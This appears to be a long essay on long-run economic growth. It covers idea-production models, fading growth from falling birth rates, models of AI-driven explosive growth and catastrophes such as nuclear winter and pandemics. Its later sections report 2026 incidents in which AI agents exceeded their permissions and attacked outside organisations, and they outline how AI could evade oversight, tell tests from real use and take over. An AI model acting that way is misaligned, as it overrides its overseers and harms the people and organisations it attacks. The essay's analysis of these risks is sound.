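The economic argument can supply a nearer date. Economists often describe the production of ideas with this equation:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, so dA/dt is the rate at which new ones arrive. L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ measures how productive research is overall. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas; if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old discoveries help researchers make new ones, and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made. Jones's simpler formula, with its exponent −β, is the same equation with δ and λ set to 1 and β equal to 1 − φ.

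The long-run growth rate follows in two steps. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, g:

g = δ · L^λ · A^(φ−1)

For g to stay constant, the two changing terms on the right must cancel out. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, then L^λ grows at λn, while A^(φ−1) changes at (φ − 1)g. Setting the sum of these to zero gives:

g = λn / (1 − φ)

This holds when φ is below 1, where research has to keep expanding to sustain growth, as in Jones's Red Queen race. At exactly 1, a fixed number of researchers could keep growth going for ever, as in the earlier models of Paul Romer and others. The long-run growth rate does not depend on the constant δ, so a reform that made all research permanently twice as productive would speed up growth for a while and raise incomes permanently, but the growth rate would eventually return to where it was heading before.

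The table gives an example of how fast growth could fade. If ideas and income both grow at 2% a year, the 5.5% yearly rise in research effort that Jones and his co-authors found necessary implies that (1 − φ)/λ is about 2.75. In the table, λ is set to 1, growth starts at 2%, and all growth is assumed to come from ideas.

| Yearly change in research effort | Income after 100 years (today = 1) | Growth rate by then | Long-run growth rate |
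|---|---|---|---|
| +5.5% | 7.4 | 2% | 2% |
| +1% | 2.3 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.3% | 0 |
| −1% | 1.7 | 0.2% | 0 |

With a fixed research workforce, growth would halve in 18 years. Real economies would probably slow more gradually, because they can invest more, educate more people and borrow ideas from abroad. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones emphasises that an economy can take a very long time to settle at its long-run rate.

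The evidence for these numbers comes mainly from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They reasoned that if ideas were not getting harder to find, growth rates would rise and fall with the number of researchers. They compared the two for the American economy as a whole, for crops such as corn and wheat, for deaths from cancer and heart disease, and for individual firms. In general, research effort had risen steeply while growth rates had stayed level or fallen.

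Computer chips are their best-known example. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore contributed less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as before, a drop of roughly half every decade.

The result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and his colleagues count a given percentage improvement as one unit of progress. If they counted the number of transistors added to a chip each year instead, a researcher in 2014 would have achieved far more than one in 1971. Jones says in the lecture that it would be more accurate to call β the rate at which productivity growth becomes harder to achieve. That is enough to support the forecast that growth will fade, because the 2% a year that people expect is also a percentage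 improvement.

Critics accept the measurements but dispute the cause. A common explanation for the decline is that each generation has to learn more before it can add anything. Scientists are older when they do their best work, they work in larger teams, and they change fields less often. But new theories can make old knowledge unnecessary. Astronomers who adopted Copernicus's system no longer had to master the elaborate circles of the Earth-centred system. Scientists can also use an electron microscope or a laptop without knowing how to build one. The critics argue that universities and funding bodies have decayed, that cautious reviewers favour older researchers and safe projects, and that reform could undo much of the decline.

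That may well be true of universities, but it explains computer chips poorly. Chip companies face fierce competition and don't depend on academic grant committees, yet their research also became far less productive per person. If the critics are right, better institutions would raise δ, which in this model lifts growth only temporarily. Karnofsky compares research to mining, where miners take the easiest deposits first. He thinks cultural and institutional reform could help, but matters much less than the number of people who get the chance to innovate.

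### A shrinking population

The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a long time. A country can send more students into science, and talented people in poor countries can gain the education and contacts they now lack. But the share of people who can become researchers has a ceiling, realistically far below 100%. In the long run, growth in the number of researchers has to match population growth, and birth rates are falling almost everywhere.

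The United Nations estimated in 2024 that world fertility was about 2.25 children per woman, just above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population stable. More than half of all countries were already below 2.1. In the UN's central projection, world population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, then falls. The rise averages only about 0.4% a year. With the values in the worked example, that rate would sustain growth in ideas of less than 0.2% a year.

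In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones examines what happens if the population declines. Most growth models assume that population is constant or growing. When it shrinks in his model, new ideas eventually stop coming, and income per person levels off while the population falls towards zero. He calls this outcome the Empty Planet and contrasts it with an Expanding Cosmos, in which population and living standards both keep growing. He also finds that a society can get trapped in the Empty Planet outcome if it waits too long to adopt the policies that would lead to the Expanding Cosmos.

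If the number of researchers falls at a yearly rate m, the stock of ideas can never exceed this multiple of its present size:

(1 + (1 − φ)g / (λm))^(1/(1−φ))

With the same values as before and a decline of 1% a year, the ceiling is about 2, so income per person would double only once more. A slower decline of 0.5% a year would raise the ceiling only to about 2.5.

Nobody can forecast birth rates over centuries with much confidence. Naudé cites a 2013 projection in which the world's population falls to between 2.3 and 2.9 billion by 2200 if every region converges on Europe's fertility rate at the time, about 1.5 children per woman. A small recovery in fertility would change that result greatly. For the next few decades, the share of people who do research matters more than the size of the population, and China and India still have many people who could become researchers. Jones's argument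 is therefore stronger as a reason to doubt permanent 2% growth than as a forecast for 2050.

### What a fade would mean for a sharp break

A fade is too slow to be a table-flip, even if the population shrinks, since a population falling by 1% a year would take 69 years to halve. Murphy describes how a fade could become more sudden. People invest partly because they expect growth, so investment could dry up quickly if they stopped expecting it. He also thinks humanity may already be using more than the planet can sustain, in which case the economy would shrink instead of levelling off. These are possibilities and not estimates, and either would be a new cause of collapse in addition to the fade.

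Some people who expect growth to fade think this makes an AI-driven break matter more. Karnofsky expects stagnation by default but argues that something like advanced AI could cause an explosion of innovation. On that view, continued 2% growth is a less safe assumption than it appears, even though it lies between the two. AI could also make a very large difference without causing an explosion. In the worked example, AI that only kept growth at 2% would leave people almost four times as rich after a century as a fixed research workforce would, although a chart of income would show no break.

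Fading growth makes the break more important but not more likely, and could even delay it. AI developers need better chips, and improving chips is among the clearest cases of research getting harder. A slower-growing economy would also have less money to spend on building AI systems. The delay would matter less if AI arrived before growth had slowed much, or if AI systems took over enough of the research to make up for having fewer human researchers.

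## The case that AI could make growth explode

If AI systems could do research as well as people can, the number of researchers would no longer depend on birth rates. It would depend on how many computers the economy could build and run, and a richer economy can build more of them. The case for explosive growth rests on that change, and it has four premises:

- More minds find more ideas, and more ideas raise output.
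- For most of history, extra output fed extra people, so ideas led to more minds and more minds led to more ideas.
- From about 1880, birth rates in the richest countries fell even as incomes rose. Extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous, which broke the loop.
- AI that can do the work of researchers and other workers would close the loop again, because output can buy more AI.

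The loop is powerful because nobody has to invent the same thing twice. A country that doubled its workers, machines and land could double its output with the technology it already had, by running a second copy of every farm and factory. If its technology also improved, output would more than double. Growth can therefore speed up when extra output increases all the inputs together.

An economy can always invest extra output in more machines, but machines alone are not enough to make growth explode. Davidson imagines an economy that keeps making laptops and handing them out. Eventually another laptop adds nothing because nobody is left to use it, whereas AI could replace both the laptop and its user.

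Economists dispute how much the loop drove growth before 1880, but the case does not depend entirely on this. Davidson finds that, under many plausible settings, models built to explain only modern growth also produce an explosion once machines can replace workers.

### The Duplicator and digital people

In *The Most Important Century*, the collected edition of his Cold Takes series, Karnofsky isolates the mechanism with a thought experiment. He borrows the Duplicator, a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies anyone who steps inside. In his version, the copy is a normal adult with all the original's memories and skills. Each copy costs something, but people can make as many as they want.

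Karnofsky argues that much of today's economy depends on a few people whose time is scarce. Some copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on gene editing, could follow up every experiment she has no time for, while others retrained in physics or computer science. A child needs about twenty years and a great deal of parental care to become a researcher, but with the Duplicator, the research workforce could grow as fast as people could pay for copies. Karnofsky thinks that alone could make growth explode.

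The copies are no smarter than the originals, so the thought experiment shows that growth could explode without superhuman intelligence if there were a cheap and quick way to add capable minds. A thousand copies of Doudna might still duplicate one another's work, an effect represented by a λ below 1 in the ideas equation.

Digital people would be simulations of human minds on computers, and Karnofsky thinks they are probably possible. Their owners or operators could copy them, pause them, reset them or run them faster. A digital researcher running at ten times human speed would do a year's thinking in about five weeks. AI systems with the same skills would have the same effect, even if they did not imitate a brain. But unlike the Duplicator's copies, a mind in a data centre has no body to do physical work with, so its ideas could take much longer to change the physical economy.

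### The mathematics of the loop

In the ideas equation, new ideas arrive at the rate δ · L^λ · A^φ, where L is the number of researchers and A is the stock of ideas. Suppose AI does all the research, a fixed share of output pays for it, and the price of an AI researcher stays the same. Suppose also that output rises in proportion to A. Then L rises in proportion to A as well, and the equation becomes:

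dA/dt = a · A^(1+ε), where ε = λ + φ − 1

The constant a collects the things that do not change. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of a · A^ε. If ε is zero, growth is constant. If ε is negative, growth slows as A rises, and if ε is positive, growth speeds up. With a starting growth rate of g, the solution is:

A after t years = A today × (1 − ε·g·t)^(−1/ε)

When ε is positive, the expression in brackets shrinks to zero after 1/(ε·g) years, and A becomes infinite. With g = 2% and ε = 0.5, that takes 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years.

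| Years | Growth rate at that moment | Stock of ideas (today = 1) | The same at a steady 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 80 | 10% | 25 | 4.9 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 5.9 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 | 7.1 |

The growth rate takes half the century to double and does not reach 30% until year 93. Most of the change comes in the last few years.

No real quantity becomes infinite. The equation holds only while each extra unit of output produces as much research as the one before, and that would stop once energy, materials or useful discoveries ran short. The infinity therefore means that growth would keep accelerating until it hit such limits, but the equation doesn't show when that would happen. For example, if energy use rose in step with the stock of ideas, waste heat would be warming the planet by about 0.7°C in year 88, when growth was only 16%. Davidson adds that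 economists never intend a growth model to apply at every scale, and that in some models growth keeps rising without output ever reaching infinity.

### When the loop explodes and when it fades

In this simple version, whether growth explodes depends on whether ε is positive. Davidson quotes two estimates of φ: 0.5, based on 10,000 years of population and income, and about −2, based on modern American research. If λ is 1, the first gives the ε of 0.5 used above. The second gives an ε of about −2, and growth then falls from 2% to 1% in 25 years even though rising output keeps paying for more AI researchers. If ideas are getting harder to find as quickly as the modern data suggest, automating research alone would not make growth explode across the whole economy.

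The models that do explode add a second loop, in which AI also does the ordinary work of producing goods and services. Output can then buy workers and machines as well as researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, derive this condition for growth to accelerate:

r + d > 1

Here r is the percentage by which 1% more research effort eventually raises productivity, and d is the percentage by which 1% more AI workers and machines raise output. If output rises by 1% and the economy spends the extra in its usual proportions, it gets 1% more research, which eventually adds r% to output, and 1% more AI workers and machines, which add d%. If r + d is more than 1, each round of spending raises output by more than the last, and if it is less than 1, the increases shrink towards zero.

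Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be 0.32, the same estimate that FAI uses to argue for diminishing returns. If duplicating every workplace would double output, d is 1 and the total is 1.32. Growth explodes as long as the total is above 1, so d must be above 0.68. It could fall below that if, for example, more than a third of production depended on land or other things that nobody can make more of.

These values imply a gentler acceleration than the worked example. With λ again set to 1, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives an ε for output of about 0.24. Starting from 2% growth, output would become infinite in about 200 years. But AI workers would probably raise the starting rate too, and from 20% it would take only about 20 years. The timing therefore depends as much on the size of that first jump as on the feedback loop.

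Their second model estimates the jump without including new ideas. Investors buy more AI workers and machines, and growth depends on how much the economy saves and what an AI worker costs. The table applies their formula to an economy that saves 20% of its output.

| Cost of an AI system that does one person's work | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% |
| $15,000 | 30% |
| $1,500 | about 150% |

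Erdil and Besiroglu's central figure in 2023 was $15,000. They based it on the price of computer chips and an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. They also consider an estimate ten times as high, which moves the economy to the top row. They leave out the cost of robots and the rise in chip prices that higher demand would cause. They also ignore wear and obsolescence. If equipment lost 30% of its value a year, the economy would have to save 40% of its output instead of 20% to grow as fast. The calculation is better evidence that growth depends heavily on the cost of AI labour than that growth would be 30%.

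Automation that stops partway produces a one-off rise. In Erdil and Besiroglu's third model, AI does some tasks in practically unlimited amounts while people share out the rest among themselves. Output rises by this factor:

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

The negative number ρ measures how poorly tasks substitute for one another. At ρ = −1, which is within the range economists estimate for labour and capital, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by 4, and automating 90% multiplies it by 100. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, automating half would only double output.

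The annual growth rate depends on how long such a rise takes. A hundredfold increase over ten years means growth of 58% a year, while the same increase over eighty years means about 6%. A fourfold increase over ten years means about 15% a year, which is fast enough for a table-flip but not for explosive growth. The formula also assumes a supply of AI labour that did not exist when they wrote. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

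### Davidson's survey and the GATE model

Davidson examines how much a range of published models would have to change to produce growth above 30%. In one, capital and labour each earn a fixed share of income, with capital's share at about 40%. Growth would explode if that share rose above 75% in both ordinary production and research, so people could still be doing some of the work. He thinks this is unlikely within a couple of decades on current trends but possible by 2100. In other models, growth explodes if enough capital can entirely replace any worker. Replacing workers only in research, or only in the production of goods, may not be enough.

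Davidson acknowledges that the models explain modern growth fairly well, but that their forecasts are untested for a modern economy in which labour could be bought like machinery, because nobody has observed one. He also discusses seven tests by the economist William Nordhaus for signs that fast progress in computing was about to transform the American economy. Five showed no movement in that direction, and the other two showed movement so slow that an explosion would come around 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt an explosion before about 2040. But Nordhaus's data ended in 2014, so they don't cover any effects of AI since then.

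Epoch AI went further and built a simulation, described in *GATE* (2025). In it, investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software, which together determine the effective computing power available. More computing power automates more tasks, automation raises output, and part of that output is reinvested. The simulation penalizes expanding too quickly, and tasks that AI cannot yet do can limit the gains from automating the others.

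With GATE's default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027, according to the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists a 30% boost from Epoch AI's model, 0.25% to 0.6% from a study for the OECD and 0.29% from one for the European Central Bank. Most of the gap comes from differences in the question being studied. Small estimates like these usually start, as Acemoglu's does, from what existing tools can do, whereas GATE assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate every task.

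The default results assume that an imaginary planner makes every investment decision to maximise consumption, and in the basic version the planner also knows the future, so they don't forecast what investors and governments will do. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that this planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion commitment for OpenAI's Stargate project. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that such predictions are unrealistic, and that the simulation assumes AI without a body can replace people in every task, though many tasks would need robots. A commentary, *On not feeling the AGI*, argues that leaving out legal and social obstacles removes the questions that matter most unless progress is overwhelming.

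Another omission lowers the growth that GATE projects. The model includes research on chips and software but no technical progress in the rest of the economy, so it lacks most of the ideas feedback loop. Its designers explain that they left the loop out because it would often produce hyperbolic growth, and a planner cannot sensibly maximise consumption that becomes infinite. They also note that in models that rely only on accumulating inputs, growth usually levels off after full automation. GATE therefore supports the claim that a large supply of AI labour could be enough for explosive growth, but it provides little evidence about the ideas loop.

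These models all assume AI that can replace most or all human labour, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Given that assumption, Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not, which they define as a probability of 33% to 66%. They think anything below 20% would be unreasonably low, but they warn against high confidence because the models extrapolate far beyond the conditions in which economists have tested them. That seems fair, since the models make a strong case that explosive growth would be possible with such AI but a much weaker case that it would happen.

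### An explosion in software alone

An intelligence explosion might begin with AI systems improving the methods developers use to train and run AI. The same chips would then run more AI researchers, or better ones, which would find further improvements. In Pethokoukis's interview *Acceleration though AI-automated R&D*, Davidson pointed out that this loop needs no extra chips, new chip factories or other changes in the physical world.

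The simple equation applies here if A is the efficiency of AI software. With the number of chips fixed, the effective number of AI researchers rises with A, so the loop accelerates when ε is positive. This acceleration could come much sooner than in the economy as a whole because software improves much faster. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the efficiency of image-recognition software doubled every 9 or 16 months. Starting from the faster rate, with an ε of 0.5, the equation would reach infinity in a little over two years instead of 100. This is only an illustration, because ε for AI research could be negative.

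A software explosion could have little immediate effect on GDP. National accounts include AI mainly through what customers pay for it and what companies invest in it, and both are small compared with the world economy. If an AI company's sales doubled from $50 billion to $100 billion, the increase would add about 0.05% to a $100 trillion world economy. Systems that a company kept for its own research might add even less. The systems could become far more capable before most businesses began using them.

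An explosion that included chips, robots and factories would have to show up in GDP, because it would be a vast increase in the goods and services GDP measures. World output cannot grow 30% a year unless people buy far more of many things, including things that someone has to build, move or grow. Software might lead to such an explosion by designing better robots and better ways to make them. But it might stall first, because making robots in large numbers takes materials, energy and construction.

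Steady GDP figures would be good evidence that the whole-economy explosion had not begun, but they would reveal little about whether AI research was accelerating inside a few companies. A software explosion that never changed world output would not be a table-flip under the four tests, however important it was for science or military power.

### Whether GDP would capture the change

A sceptic could also argue that even an explosion in growth across the whole economy might not appear in the statistics. Statisticians are slow to include new products and struggle to measure improvements in quality. GDP also leaves out much of the benefit people get from free services such as online encyclopedias and search engines.

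Erdil and Besiroglu reply that past measurement errors have been far too small to hide growth of 30%. One study they cite found that counting free online content would have raised American growth by about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5%. Other studies found larger effects, but still only tenths of a percentage point. Revisions to American GDP have also shown no strong tendency to go upward or downward. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that faulty measurement would hide an explosion at between 10% and 33%.

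Those studies come from years when most products resembled the previous year's. Comparing prices would be much harder if half the goods on sale had not existed a year earlier, so the uncertainty is probably larger than past errors suggest. But mistakes could go either way, and statisticians might report explosive growth that had not happened.

Even if GDP didn't reflect the change, other measures probably would. Electricity use, chip production and the number of robots at work do not depend on how statisticians value a new product. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that rapid growth in these, or in military strength, would matter in much the same way as rapid GDP growth. The objection is therefore a good reason to watch more than one measure, but it gives little support for expecting an ordinary future.

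### Whether societies would choose to slow it

Governments and companies could also deliberately prevent explosive growth. They could limit the largest training runs, restrict the data that developers may use, or require human supervision in courts and hospitals. Limits on training runs are practical for a time because large data centres are easy to find.

Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. Countries that held back would give up enormous wealth and perhaps military advantage, and Davidson notes that explosive growth might need only one country to go ahead. Better software also makes a given level of AI cheaper to train, so enforcement would need ever more surveillance. Erdil and Besiroglu compare the problem with nuclear arms control, which has limited the spread of weapons without stopping it. England had less success when it tried, from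 the 1780s, to stop industrial machines and skilled workers from leaving. Smuggling was common, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

They did allow that large, visible AI failures might frighten people into acting, and events in 2026 partly tested this. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to coordinate the pace of progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. OpenAI paused training again that month and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*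 (2026).

Other events of the year support Erdil and Besiroglu's doubts. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). President Donald Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

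The pauses show that a leading company will accept delays when its own systems alarm it, which makes deliberate slowing more plausible than it looked in 2023. But OpenAI acted alone and in response to specific safety failures, and a pause of a few weeks postpones explosive growth without changing how it unfolds. Preventing explosive growth would take rules that held in every major economy for decades.

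How long a deliberate slowdown would have to last depends on what it was meant to prevent. If full automation would eventually raise output a hundredfold, spreading that rise evenly over a little more than 18 years would keep growth below 30% a year. Keeping growth too slow for a table-flip would take about 47 years, assuming the economy would otherwise have grown 3% a year. The possibility of a deliberate slowdown is therefore a better reason to doubt explosive growth than to doubt a table-flip.

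## The case that a catastrophe could end growth

The path of growth could also break downward. A disaster can kill workers, wreck factories and power stations, or cut countries off from one another. Whether the resulting fall in output amounts to a table-flip depends mostly on the years afterwards, which could go in three ways:

- Deep loss with recovery: output drops, then grows fast enough to rejoin its old path within a few decades.
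- A lasting fall: growth may resume, but output stays far below the old path for generations.
- Extinction: nobody is left to produce anything.

Only a lasting fall in output or extinction counts as collapse. Suppose a disaster halves world output, which would otherwise have grown 3% a year. To catch up with the path it would have followed within 35 years of the disaster, the economy would have to grow about 5% a year throughout. It grew roughly that fast from 1950 to 1973, its fastest quarter-century on record, and then slowed. At 4% a year, catching up would take 72 years.

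### What national disasters have done

Economists have good records of disasters on a national scale. Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, collected figures for output per person in 36 countries and found 152 falls of at least 10% from a peak to the next low point. In any year, a country had about a 3.5% chance of entering such a disaster. Output fell by 21% on average, over about three and a half years. An earlier count by Barro alone used a threshold of 15%, which gave a yearly chance of 1.7% and an average fall of 29%.

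The table uses a slightly larger group of 39 countries and leaves out five other disasters of the 1930s, including a 31% fall in Spain during its civil war.

| Period | Disasters | Average fall in output per person |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1914 | 45 | 16% |
| First World War | 27 | 21% |
| 1920s | 15 | 18% |
| Great Depression | 22 | 22% |
| Second World War | 25 | 36% |
| Since the Second World War | 30 | about 17% |

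Ten of the economic disasters of the 1920s reached their low point in 1920 or 1921, soon after the great influenza epidemic. Marketplace (2009) quotes an estimate by Barro and a student that the epidemic accounted for 13 depressions, which would make it the fourth-worst economic event since 1870.

The two world wars and the Great Depression had surprisingly little effect on average growth. In the richer countries, output per person grew just over 1.4% a year from 1914 to 1947, as it had from 1870 to 1913. Averaging yearly rates overstates growth in a turbulent period, because a 50% fall followed by a 50% rise averages to zero but leaves the economy a quarter smaller. Even so, growth continued, and its rate doubled after 1947.

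In *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2010) compared household consumption in 24 countries with their estimate of the path it would have followed without disasters. On average, consumption fell by about 30% over six years, and about half of that loss was permanent. Permanent losses varied widely. France lost only about 7% from the Second World War, whereas South Korea lost 48% from a disaster that they date from 1940 to 1960 and that included the Korean War. South Korea grew rich afterwards, though from a much lower starting point.

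### Why recovery has been the rule

Germany and Japan are the best-known examples of recovery. Japanese output per person fell by 50%. Barro and Ursúa estimate that German output per person had fallen by 74% by 1946. Older figures, whose compiler assumed a straight line from 1944 to 1946, show a smaller fall. An economy that has lost 74% must grow nearly fourfold to recover. West Germany did so in about ten years, which implies growth of around 14% a year.

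It could grow that fast because the war had destroyed things that engineers, mechanics and managers still knew how to replace. When skilled people are short of machines, each new machine adds a great deal to output, so investment earns unusually high returns until the shortage ends. Some output had also been lost only because supplies were disrupted. A factory with no coal produces nothing, but it can restart as soon as someone repairs the railway that brings its coal.

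It is doubtful how far this carries over to a worldwide disaster. Nakamura and colleagues estimate a 3.7% yearly chance of a "world disaster", one that strikes many countries at once. Taken literally, that makes another almost certain within a century. But they identify only three, the two world wars and the Great Depression, and none came close to halving world output. In their model, a country has a 62% chance of being drawn into a world disaster, so more than a third of countries would typically escape and could help the others. If the countries were all the same size, a typical world disaster would cut total consumption by about a fifth.

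The records also leave out some of the worst cases. Barro and Ursúa excluded Malaysia and Singapore because they lacked usable figures for the Second World War. This avoided counting only the calm years, but the sample still favours countries whose statistical offices kept working.

Could the national records at least show how often a much larger disaster should happen? *Downturns Are Not Existential Risks*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, draws on a study that fitted a formula to the sizes of past disasters. The post quotes the formula as

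f(z) = A · z^(−α)

where z is normal output divided by output in the disaster, so that a fall of 50% gives a z of 2, and α is about 5. With that value, about one disaster in ten would reach a fall of 50%, and one in 6,600 would reach 90%. The study's 95% range for α runs from 3.5 to 7, and the chance of a 90% fall then varies from one in 240 to one in 530,000. Nobody has observed a fall that large. Only eight of the disasters in Barro and Ursúa's tables reached 50%, and all eight happened in the Second World War.

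The formula supports the post's title because it implies that ordinary depressions and wars very rarely grow into something that ends a civilization. But it is little help in judging causes that are missing from the record, such as years without a summer.

### The Black Death

The Black Death, the plague that reached Sicily in 1347, is the closest historical example of a continental collapse. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020) report in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* that it killed 30% to 50% of people in Europe and the Middle East within five years. They describe it as an unusually pure test of how losing people affects an economy, because it left buildings, tools, land and livestock untouched.

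Output per person fell very little during the Black Death. In England it dropped by 6% between 1348 and 1349, in Spain by about 3%, and in northern Italy by about 1.5%. These figures understate the economic loss because they leave out the lost output of people who died. Jedwab and colleagues put English mortality at around 55%. If survivors each produced 6% less, England's total output fell by nearly 60%. If this had happened worldwide, it would have met the size and speed criteria for a table-flip.

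It would also have passed the persistence test. *Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020), a companion study of European cities, found that they took up to two centuries, on average, to regain their earlier populations. London may have replaced most of its losses within a decade, largely through migration, but Florence took many centuries to recover and Winchester never did.

The survivors eventually did well in much of Europe. Wages rose, and serfdom declined in the west because landlords had to compete for scarce workers. Economists often explain this with Malthus's model, in which farmland is scarce and fewer people means more land for each. A rival explanation, based on Adam Smith, is that prosperity depends on large markets and specialised trades, which a plague destroys. Jedwab and colleagues find evidence for both. Northern Italy fits Malthus's model, while English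 output per person rose less than wages did. In Spain, where land was already plentiful, wages and output per person fell until the end of the century.

Smith's account fits a modern economy far better. Very little of its income comes from land, and a chip factory or a hospital needs thousands of specialists and suppliers. Spain may therefore be a better guide than England to what would follow a modern plague. Fourteenth-century Europe was also barely growing, so it had no 2% growth path to return to.

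### Nuclear war and the food supply

Karnofsky takes his list of possible causes of collapse from *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. The list includes nuclear war, pandemics, advanced AI and climate change, which would stop growth in quite different ways. It excludes asteroids and other natural disasters as unlikely.

Nuclear war would end growth first by destroying productive capacity. The United States, Europe and Russia produce nearly half of the world's output, so a war that ruined all three could come close to meeting the size test through blast and fire alone. The evidence for this part of the case is solid because the effects of nuclear weapons on buildings and people are well understood.

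If the theory of nuclear winter is right, more people would die of hunger after a nuclear war than in the attacks themselves. Burning cities would produce soot, and intense fires would carry some of it above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out. Sunlight would warm the soot, which would rise further and spread around the world. Less sunlight would then reach the ground for several years, lowering temperatures and reducing rainfall. In a 2022 article in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues fed these changes into models of crops and fisheries, and compared the remaining food with what each country's people need.

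| War | Soot in the upper atmosphere | Deaths from the explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | about 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | about 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | about 5.3 billion |

Three to four years after the largest war, crops would supply about 90% fewer calories. Most of the soot would be gone after about a decade, so farming could recover long before the population did. If the world lost three-quarters of its people, its population would have to double twice to recover. That would take 70 years even at 2% a year, about the fastest the world's population has ever grown.

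The weakest part of the estimate is the amount of soot, which Xia and colleagues took as a starting point. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a global winter. Nuclear-winter researchers replied that the simulation covered an area with too little to burn and stopped too early. Nobody can settle the matter by experiment, and the fires of Hiroshima and of past wars are only a partial guide. The amount of soot also depends on the targets, since strikes on missile silos in open country would produce much less than strikes on cities.

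The famine figures also assume that countries stop trading food and adapt only in limited ways. People might plant hardier crops, harvest seaweed or eat the grain they now feed to animals, and some countries might share food. But the study leaves out the loss of fuel, fertiliser and transport, which could make hunger worse. Billions of deaths seem possible but far from established. Extinction looks unlikely even in the worst case, because Australia and New Zealand could still grow much of their food. The worst case seems likely to cause a lasting fall in output, while a regional war with little soot would more likely end in recovery.

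### Engineered pandemics

A pandemic could stop essential services without damaging any machines, because illness and fear could keep workers away from power stations, ports and food warehouses at the same time. The failure of one service would soon disrupt the others. Little is known about how many workers can be absent from a modern economy before this happens, and Covid-19 killed too small a share of them to test the limit.

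People could design a disease worse than any in nature. Natural pathogens evolve to spread and are under no pressure to be as deadly as possible, whereas a weapon-maker could try to combine easy transmission, a long period without symptoms, and a high death rate. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme, so it is plausible that someone would try this, but much less certain that anyone could succeed.

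AI could enable more people to try to make biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The tests did not show that the models would actually help. Growing, stabilising and releasing a pathogen takes much more than good answers to questions, and there is limited public evidence on how much AI helps with the practical work.

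How long the economic damage lasted would depend on whether the threat ended. After a single outbreak, survivors would inherit more buildings and machines than they could use, and output per person might recover within years, although total output would stay low for as long as the population did. But a group that could release one pathogen could release another. In 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Such bacteria could persist in soil and water and infect crops as well as people. The scientists thought it would take at least a decade to create them, and called for research to stop before that point.

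### Loss of control over AI

An AI catastrophe is unusual because it need not reduce output. If AI systems pursued their own goals and took control of factories, laboratories and power supplies, output might explode while people died or lost all say in what it was for. Output would be more likely to collapse if the systems did great damage, for instance by disabling power grids or provoking a war, but could not run an economy themselves.

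For humans to lose control of AI systems, the systems would need harmful goals, the ability to evade human oversight, and enough practical power to keep control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ways, including working on their own for longer. Models had also become better at telling tests from real use, which makes tests less reliable. The experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was.

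Incidents later in 2026, in which AI agents exceeded their permissions and attacked outside organisations, make the early steps less hypothetical. They show that systems can pursue a narrow objective by means their developers did not intend, and that large numbers of them can do so together. The developers could still find the agents and switch them off, so the case for a permanent loss of control rests on an argument about more capable systems, with some supporting evidence from present ones. History also provides no basis for estimating how long the effects would last. Damaged networks might take months to repair, but nobody could undo a successful takeover.

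### Extreme climate change

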